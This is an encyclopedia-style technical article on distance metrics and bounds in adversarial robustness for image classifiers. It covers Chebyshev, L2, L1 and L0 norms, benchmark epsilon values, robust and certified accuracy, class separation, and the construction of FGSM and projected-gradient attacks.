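# Chebyshev distance and other closeness bounds in adversarial robustness

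## Adversarial examples, distances and the closeness bound

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that a classifier labels incorrectly even though it is close to one the classifier labels correctly. In the usual example, someone changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such errors.

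Measuring robustness requires a definition of "close". Researchers choose a way to measure the distance between two inputs and set a bound, usually written ε (epsilon), on how far the changed input may be from the original. The most common choice is the Chebyshev distance, or L∞ ("L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single number in the input. These choices can strongly affect how robust a network appears. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network which withstands small changes spread over a whole image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few places.

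### Images as lists of numbers

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (its channels). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. An image x is then a point in $[0,1]^d$, where d is the length of the list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. ImageNet, the other collection that most robustness measurements use, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

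A classifier maps such a point to a label. The network computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x).$$

Changing x to x′ adds a perturbation δ = x′ − x, which is a list of d numbers. Judging whether δ is small requires reducing those d numbers to a single number.

### Four distances

Research on adversarial robustness mostly relies on four ways of doing that:

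- Chebyshev distance (L∞), the largest change in any one coordinate: $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$
- L2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$
- L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes: $\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|$
- L0 distance, the number of coordinates that differ: $\#\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}$

Take a grey-scale image of only four pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and change it to x′ = (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40). The perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Its largest entry in absolute value is 0.04, which is the Chebyshev distance. The L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, the L1 distance is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, and the L0 distance is 2. Here is the same calculation for that input and two others:

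| Changed input | Chebyshev | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| (0.54, 0.24, 0.84, 0.44) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 |
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.90, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

The nearest of these inputs to x depends on which of the four distances we use. A Chebyshev bound of 0.05 allows the image with all four pixels brightened and excludes the one with a single pixel raised by 0.10. An L0 bound of 1 does the reverse.

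L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit is L∞, the Chebyshev distance, which equals the largest absolute change to any coordinate. L0 counts the changed coordinates, so unlike the others it stays the same when a perturbation is doubled. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count changed pixels instead, so a pixel with all three colour channels altered adds 1 to their total rather than 3. L0 figures from different papers can therefore differ by up to a factor of three for the same perturbation.

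The inputs within a distance ε of x form a region that researchers call a ball, whatever its shape. The ball is round under L2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε under the Chebyshev distance, where each coordinate can change by up to ε in either direction independently of the others.

### The definition and its two free choices

Suppose the network labels x correctly, so that C(x) equals the true label y. Then x has an adversarial example within ε, under a distance D, if

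$$\text{there exists } x' \in [0,1]^d \text{ with } D(x, x') \le \epsilon \text{ and } C(x') \neq y.$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives essentially this definition. It notes that papers differ over whether the network must classify the original correctly. Without that condition, an image that the network already misclassifies counts as its own adversarial example at distance zero, which mixes ordinary errors with adversarial ones. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with no original or distance involved.

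The formula does not specify the distance D or the radius ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. This seems the right way to read any robustness claim, since "this network is robust" is neither true nor false until both are specified. The sensible choice also depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues observe that L0 may suit binary features better than L∞, and that the size of the change may not matter for malware, since the attacker only needs a program that still does its harm and passes the detector.

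The formula compares C(x′) with y, the true label of x, so it assumes that a change of size ε never alters what the picture shows. This is true only if ε is small enough.

The words "there exists" mean that the ball contains a misclassified point, whether or not anybody ever finds it. An attack is a procedure that searches the ball for such a point. Misclassified points can exist and still be hard to find, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Working with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used optimisation to find perturbations that made a small network fail on every training image. The average perturbation had a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel. When they instead added random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, the network erred on only 4.3% of images. They described adversarial examples as "pockets"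 that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

### Threat models

The bound is only one part of a threat model, which fully states what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A spammer, for instance, wants spam classed as ordinary mail and gains nothing from the reverse.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, though for most attacks on images the network's weights are what matter. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs, which NIST calls query access. Gray-box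 attacks fall between the two. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences with white-box attacks, because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so hiding the weights may make a misclassified point harder to find but doesn't remove it from the ball.

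D and ε define the permitted changes, and Carlini and colleagues are strict about them. If a defence claims to resist perturbations with an L2 length of at most 1.5, an adversarial example with a Chebyshev distance below 0.1 does not refute that claim, because the claim did not cover Chebyshev distance. They still regard such a result as useful, since it may show that the defence is of limited practical value.

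### Robust accuracy and minimum adversarial distance

To get from single images to a score for a network, researchers take a set of test images with known labels. For each image, the minimum adversarial distance is the distance to the nearest misclassified input:

$$r(x) = \min \{ D(x, x') : x' \in [0,1]^d,\ C(x') \neq y \}.$$

If the network already gets x wrong, r(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball, which is the share with r(x) > ε. Plotting it against ε gives a curve that starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises.

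If five test images have minimum adversarial distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 20/255 under the Chebyshev metric, ordinary accuracy is 80%, because the network misclassifies one image even without a perturbation. Robust accuracy is 60% at a bound of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255.

In practice nobody knows these distances. A ball in 3,072 dimensions contains far too many points to check. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy from above and below.

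An attack can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it. A misclassified point inside the ball proves that the image is not robust at that bound. If the attack finds no such point, the image is usually counted as robust, although the search may have been poor. Suppose that an attack on the five images misses the point at 5/255 and finds nothing nearer than 11/255 for that image. At a bound of 8/255, the reported robust accuracy is then 60%, while the true value is 40%. Scionis and colleagues stress that readers cannot tell from the reported number alone whether the defence was strong or the attack weak.

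Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on its own softened outputs, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote better attacks, which succeeded against it on 100% of images.

Certificates give a lower estimate of robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within the bound around a given image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses "certified accuracy" to mean the share of images for which a verification program finds such a proof. When the program fails to find one, the image may still be robust, and the program too crude to prove it. If the verifier certifies only the image at 20/255, certified accuracy at 8/255 is 20%, and the true value lies between 20% and 60%. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark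 because they found the lower figures often far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification, and judged the figures from attacks to be usually much closer to the true value.

### How the metrics entered the field

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", measured perturbations by L2 (Euclidean) distance. They looked for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, without setting a bound ε on its size. They could only approximate these minimum adversarial distances, but they discovered that the distances were small.

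*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the Chebyshev bound and argued for it from the way computers store images. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that in absolute value, the file could not have recorded the change, so the paper argues that a classifier should not respond to it. Limiting the absolute value of every entry is the same as limiting the largest one, which is the L∞ norm of the perturbation.

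The argument from file precision only covers changes of up to one grey level. Goodfellow and colleagues, whose paper introduced the Chebyshev bound, stayed close to that limit in their ImageNet example, where their ε of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the number scale their network used. On MNIST they set ε to 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and justified it by human legibility instead. They wrote that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people still read them easily after such a change.

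By 2016 the designers of defensive distillation had claimed it was secure under both L0 and L∞, and Carlini and Wagner responded with separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. They chose these three metrics because earlier work had used them. They declined to say which was best ("we pass no judgement") and held that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

### The usual bounds

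The same deference to precedent shaped the benchmarks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, takes its bounds from the existing literature, where the aim was a bound small enough for the true label to stay the same. It ranks networks under Chebyshev and L2 bounds. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and Scionis and colleagues list the customary bounds for that test, L1 included:

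| Dataset | Chebyshev (L∞) | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

A Chebyshev bound of 8/255 lets every channel of every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range. A channel at 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and one at 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below zero. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change this much at once. The bound is also eight times the storage precision on which Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument, so that argument does not support it. Its justification has to be the claim that changes of this size leave the image's correct label the same.

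Networks still misclassify many images attacked within this bound. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for this bound and found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unchanged images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust network reached 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively, compared with 66.56% under attack for the 2021 leader. All these robust accuracies were measured using attacks, so the true values may be lower.

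## How large a small Chebyshev bound is

The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 allows only a small change to each value, but an attacker can change all 3,072 values by the full amount at once, so the total change can be large. Whether the bound counts as small therefore depends on the scale used, which could be grey levels, total change, volume or the distance between classes.

### From the largest change to the total change

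Write $\|\delta\|_\infty$, $\|\delta\|_2$ and $\|\delta\|_1$ for the size of a perturbation δ under the Chebyshev, L2 and L1 distances. The square of the largest entry is one of the d terms in the sum of squares, so the L2 length is at least the Chebyshev length. None of the d terms exceeds that square, so the whole sum is at most d times as large. Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

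The same argument without the squares gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_1 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The other two norms satisfy $\|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2$. The left inequality holds because squaring a sum of absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus nonnegative cross terms, and the right is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In all three cases, a perturbation of one coordinate reaches the lower limit, and one of equal size in every coordinate reaches the upper limit.

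The gap between the limits grows with the size of the image. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Researchers usually crop ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes d = 150,528 and √d about 388. The table shows the effect of changing every value by the full Chebyshev allowance, next to the usual bounds in the other two norms.

| Change | Norm | Length of the change | Usual bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
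| CIFAR-10, 8/255 everywhere | L2 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 everywhere | L1 | 96.4 | 12 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 everywhere | L2 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 everywhere | L1 | 2,361 | 40 | 59 |

So a perturbation that the Chebyshev benchmark allows can be 59 times too long for the L1 benchmark on the same photographs.

If a change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 bound of 0.5 allows 2.3 grey levels per value, and an L1 bound of 12 allows just under one. On ImageNet, the L1 bound of 40 allows 0.07 of a grey level per value, which an 8-bit file cannot store. An attacker who has to save the image in that format could change at most 10,200 of its 150,528 values, by one level each. The bounds allow much larger changes when only a few values are altered. On CIFAR-10, the L2 bound lets a single value move by half its range, 16 times the Chebyshev allowance, and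 the L1 bound lets twelve values go from zero to full brightness.

The L2 and L1 bounds are not settled either. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) sets them at 2 and 255 on ImageNet, while Scionis and colleagues use 3.0 and 40. One reason for choosing 2 was that robust accuracy was still reasonable there, at around 40%. That is sensible for an experiment, but it makes the bound depend on what current networks can withstand.

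### When one ball contains another

If one ball contains another, robustness throughout the larger implies robustness throughout the smaller, so one test covers both. A Chebyshev cube of radius ε lies inside the L2 ball of radius r only if √d·ε ≤ r, because its corners are at L2 distance √d·ε from the center. The L2 ball lies inside the cube only if r ≤ ε, because it extends a distance r along every axis.

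On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, an L2 ball would need a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the cube and at most 0.031 to fit inside it. The usual radius of 0.5 does neither. For an L1 ball the two limits are 96.4 and 0.031, and the usual 12 again falls between them. The L1 and L2 balls do not contain each other either, since an L1 radius would have to reach 27.7 to cover the L2 ball or shrink to 0.5 to fit inside it. The three ImageNet bounds pass the same checks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the general condition. For p < q, neither ball contains the other when

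$$\epsilon_q < \epsilon_p < d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\,\epsilon_q.$$

On normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples found by the L1 attack lay in the Chebyshev ball, and none of those found by the Chebyshev attack lay in the L1 ball.

Robustness in both the L1 and Chebyshev balls implies some robustness in L2. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 network withstands every perturbation in the L1 ball of radius 12 and in the Chebyshev ball of radius 8/255. Any perturbation outside both balls has an L2 length of at least about 0.218, so the network is also robust within that L2 radius, which is less than half the usual bound. For a linear classifier, the guaranteed radius rises to 0.618, because its flat decision boundary cannot bend inwards between the two balls. Croce and Hein (2021) found that this larger radius was the better predictor for neural networks in practice. They trained networks on pairs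 of L1 and Chebyshev bounds chosen to keep the linear prediction at about 0.62. The networks had similar L2 robustness curves even though the strict guarantee varied from 0.13 to 0.44. This result was observed in networks trained in one particular way and does not guarantee the larger radius for any of them.

### Volume and the number of images

Volume looks like a neutral way to compare balls of different shapes. The cube has volume $(2\epsilon)^d$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the volume of an L2 ball as

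$$V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(1 + d/2)}\, r^d,$$

where Γ extends the factorial, so that for CIFAR-10 the denominator is 1,536!. Ignoring the edges of the pixel range, the Chebyshev ball of 8/255 has a volume of about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ and the L2 ball of 0.5 about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰. The cube is larger by a factor of about 10⁶⁹⁶. It exceeds the L1 ball of radius 12 by about 10¹⁴⁴⁷.

These factors exaggerate the difference between the bounds, because volume raises any difference in radius to the power d. An L2 ball with the same volume as the CIFAR-10 cube has a radius of 0.84. The usual 0.5 is smaller by a factor of 1.69, and raising that factor to the power 3,072 produces the 696 digits. Raising the Chebyshev bound from 8/255 to 9/255, a single grey level, multiplies the cube's volume by 10¹⁵⁷. On ImageNet, the L2 ball is larger than the cube. Its usual radius of 3.0 is 2% larger than the equal-volume radius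 of 2.95, which gives it about 10¹²⁰¹ times the cube's volume. It makes more sense to compare the radii than the volumes.

Some researchers compare bounds across norms by matching the volumes they enclose. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) suggests this as one fair basis for comparing L2 with Chebyshev distance, but concludes that no norm is right for every application. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the approximate conversion $\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\,\epsilon_\infty$, which turns a Chebyshev bound of 0.1 on MNIST (d = 784) into an L2 bound of 1.58. Matching the volumes exactly gives 1.36. For CIFAR-10 the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, which fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels. The formula should use all 3,072 input values, which gives 62.5/255.

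*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that when a Chebyshev ball and a Euclidean ball have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as the dimension d grows. The paper's bound on this fraction is 0.98 in two dimensions, 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻²⁸⁹⁴⁶ for ImageNet.

Random points show why the cube and the L2 ball of equal volume barely overlap. If each of the 3,072 values changes by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the average squared change is ε²/3, and the L2 length is very close to ε√(d/3), or 1.00. The ball's radius is only 0.84, so such a point usually lies outside it. Conversely, a random point in the ball typically has about 120 values that have moved by more than 8/255, and a single one is enough to put it outside the cube. But the theorem is about volume, and an attack doesn't pick points at random,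 so a tiny overlap does not by itself show that a defence against one kind of perturbation fails against the other.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* instead concludes from the volume formula that the ball around an image is tiny in high dimensions. The ball is a tiny share of the space of all images, but its volume approaches zero as the dimension grows for any fixed radius, even a large one. An L2 ball of radius 10 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 46 grey levels at once, and its volume is only about 10⁻³⁹⁴.

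Counting the images within a bound measures its size without depending on units. Under a bound of 8/255, a stored value between 8 and 247 has 17 possible settings, because it can stay the same or move up or down by as much as eight. If all the values in a CIFAR-10 image are in that range, the ball around it contains 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different 8-bit images. Values closer to 0 or 255 have fewer settings. An entirely black image has nine per value, which still leaves about 10²⁹³¹ images. For an ImageNet photograph with no values near 0 or 255, a bound of 4/255 gives 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰. The first CIFAR-10 ball still contains only about one in 10³⁶¹⁸ of all possible images of that size, nearly all of which look like static.

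### Distance between classes

Since most of that space is static, a more useful comparison might be the distance from a real image to the nearest real image of something else. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this for four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label under Chebyshev distance. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. They shrank the Restricted ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels.

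| Dataset | Their ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Mean, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54 grey levels apart, against a bound of 8. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images that appear under two different labels. One SVHN image is labelled both as a one and as a five, and three Restricted ImageNet images are labelled both as cats and as dogs. With these included, the minimum distance between classes is zero, and no classifier could get every label right even without an attacker.

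If two images are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and the point halfway between them lies in both. A network gives that point one label, so if the images belong to different classes, that label must be wrong for one of them. Perfect robust accuracy therefore requires images of different classes to be at least 2ε apart, setting aside the borderline case in which the balls only touch.

Separation of more than 2ε between classes is also sufficient for an accurate classifier that is robust within ε to exist. One such classifier gives every point the label of the nearest image. Suppose x belongs to class y and x′ is within ε of x. Then x′ is more than ε from every other class, because otherwise the triangle inequality would put two classes within 2ε of each other. The classifier therefore assigns y to every point in the ε-ball around x. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this and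 conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) extends the construction to a network whose units compute the Chebyshev distance from the input to a stored vector. Two layers of these units are enough for 100% certified accuracy on any separated dataset.

The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to train one. Its classifier uses the distance to each complete class, including images that nobody has taken. The measurements show that test images are far from training images of the wrong class, but not that they are near training images of the right one. Yang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with the test images included, which gave it an unfair advantage, and it reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. Their best network without that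 advantage reached 52.32%. An ordinarily trained network classified 93.81% of unchanged test images correctly, but none under attack at a bound of 0.031. The nearest inputs it misclassified were far closer to the test images than the nearest images of another class were.

Chebyshev distance also makes separation easy. Two images are at least 54 grey levels apart if a single value differs by 54, however alike they are elsewhere, and with 3,072 values to compare, a large difference somewhere is almost certain. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, and the mean distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. This suggests that most of that distance arises because any two photographs differ a lot somewhere, whatever they show. The minimum fell more, from 0.212 to 0.125, so the closest pairs do tend to share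 a class.

This may be why separation is a poor guide to choosing a bound for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether networks do best when trained with the largest bound that separation permits. Overall accuracy was highest at less than a fifth of that bound on CIFAR-10, and at about twice that bound on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

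In data other than images, classes may not be separated at all. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found near-identical inputs with different labels in five of the 13 datasets it examined, mostly ones whose features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst dataset, separating the classes required discarding about a third of the examples. When classes overlap like this, perfect robust accuracy is impossible under any bound.

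### Distance between whole images

The margin can look quite different in another norm. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart in L2 distance. Its L2 bound is 1.58, derived from a Chebyshev bound of 0.1. Twice the L2 bound is 3.16, almost the whole L2 gap, whereas twice the Chebyshev bound is 0.2, about a quarter of the 0.737 that separates the MNIST classes in Chebyshev distance.

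For ImageNet photographs at the usual size, the largest possible L2 distance is √150,528, or about 388, between an all-black and an all-white image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet images at about 130, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 85 grey levels per value. Even the corners of the Chebyshev ball are close to its centre by comparison. A change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of 6.09, which is under 5% of the typical distance but twice the L2 benchmark bound. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also estimate that people's category judgements withstand random changes of length up to 30.

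A typical distance between photographs includes a great deal that has nothing to do with their class, such as the background and the lighting. In a theoretical model, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, separate the two. Each artificial image consists of several patches, one carrying a signal vector μ that determines the class and the rest carrying random noise. For a simplified transformer trained on attacked images, under certain conditions on the data and the training, they prove that with high probability the robust error is at most

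$$\exp\!\left(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^2\right),$$

where τ is the L2 bound on the change to each patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise and C is a constant. The bound τ enters only as a fraction of the signal's length. At half that length the exponent falls to a quarter of its value without an attacker, and as τ approaches the full length the guarantee disappears, however far apart the noise has placed the images. Real photographs come with no such vector to measure, so for them this yardstick remains out of reach.

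## How each metric shapes the attack

The shape of the allowed region determines which perturbation does the most damage. Under a Chebyshev bound, an attacker usually does best by changing every value slightly, while under an L1 bound, changing a few values a lot is often better. A short calculation for a linear classifier shows why, and the standard attacks on neural networks repeat a version of that calculation at every step.

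### The distance to a flat boundary

Take a classifier with two classes that computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where w is a list of d weights, and answers with the sign of the result. Suppose that it classifies x correctly and that f(x) is positive. Call this value the margin, m. A perturbation δ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$, so the attacker has to lower the score by m to reach the boundary. The bound limits how far the score can fall:

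- Under a Chebyshev bound ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the score falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$.
- Under an L2 bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to $\epsilon \|w\|_2$. The attacker achieves this by moving directly against the weights, $\delta = -\epsilon\, w / \|w\|_2$.
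- Under an L1 bound, the coordinates share one budget. Each unit spent on coordinate i lowers the score by $|w_i|$, so the attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight, and the score falls by $\epsilon \max_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_\infty$.

Setting each fall equal to m gives the distance to the boundary:

$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}.$$

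The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation. Lp is dual to Lq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves the general formula and extends it to attackers who can change only some of the coordinates.

Classifiers A and B have the same margin, 1.1, at the same input. A has weights (3, −1, 1, 0.5) and B has weights (2, 2, −2, 2).

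| Metric | Distance for A | Best perturbation for A | Distance for B | Best perturbation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.200 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.138 | (−0.138, −0.138, 0.138, −0.138) |
| L2 | 0.328 | (−0.293, 0.098, −0.098, −0.049) | 0.275 | (−0.138, −0.138, 0.138, −0.138) |
| L1 | 0.367 | (−0.367, 0, 0, 0) | 0.550 | (−0.55, 0, 0, 0) |

A is more robust under Chebyshev and L2 distance, and B is more robust under L1. A relies heavily on its first coordinate, which helps an L1 attacker. B's weights are all the same size, so an L1 attacker can split the budget among the coordinates in any way, and the perturbation that is best under the other two metrics is also among the best under L1. However, the absolute values of B's weights add up to 8, compared with 5.5 for A, and a larger sum helps a Chebyshev attacker.

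These formulas leave out the limits of the pixel range, which matter most under L1. Suppose the first coordinate of the input is 0.3. It can fall by only 0.3, which lowers A's score by 0.9. To lower the score by the remaining 0.2, the attacker must change coordinates with a weight of 1 by a total of 0.2, which raises the L1 distance from 0.367 to 0.5. A Chebyshev attacker moves the first coordinate by only 0.2, which is within the limit.

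### From weights to gradients

Near a given input, a neural network can behave almost linearly. Its loss, L, measures how badly its scores fit the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each input value increases, so it can take the place of a linear model's weights. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use the same duality to show that the best Lp attack of size ε raises the loss by approximately $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_q$.

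The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the Chebyshev version of this attack:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients for training, does this in a single backward pass.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and add ε times that sign to the image: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
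4. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the edge of the pixel range.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method finds the worst perturbation in the Chebyshev ball exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and perturbations bounded by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Training such a classifier on attacked inputs is equivalent to subtracting $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ from every margin, where the $L_1$ norm is the dual of the Chebyshev norm. For neural networks the method only approximates the worst perturbation, but at the same bound it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

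Random noise of the same size is much weaker than the sign perturbation because its effects mostly cancel out. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, a linear score typically changes by about $\epsilon \|w\|_2$, while the sign perturbation changes it by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. With d weights of equal size, the ratio is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Training on random noise also gives little protection against the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on sign perturbations cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random changes of ±ε left it at 86.2%.

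Other metrics need a different third step. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the L2 version, which divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs. The L1 version would put the whole budget into the input value with the largest gradient entry, as far as the pixel range allows.

### Projected gradient descent

One large step can go wrong, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update for a Chebyshev bound as

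$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, repeats the update a set number of times, and can then start again from another random point.

The projection depends on the ball. Suppose that the perturbation after a step is (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1).

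| Ball | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, ε = 0.2 | Cut every entry back to between −ε and ε | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) |
| L2, ε = 0.25 | Multiply all entries by ε divided by the L2 length, here 0.5 | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.05) |
| L1, ε = 0.5 | Reduce every entry's size by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the sizes add up to ε (here λ = 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0) |

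The Chebyshev projection keeps small entries of the perturbation unchanged and reduces large ones to the bound. The L1 projection sets small entries to zero, which is one reason L1 attacks tend to change few pixels.

The result also has to be a valid image. For the Chebyshev ball, clipping values to the pixel range afterwards still gives the nearest valid point, but for L1 it can leave part of the budget unused. If the first value can rise by at most 0.15, clipping the L1 result gives (0.15, −0.1, 0.1, 0), which uses only 0.35 of the 0.5. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) describes an exact projection that enforces both limits together and finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. Here λ falls to 0.05, and the result is (0.15, −0.15, 0.15, 0.05), which uses the whole budget.

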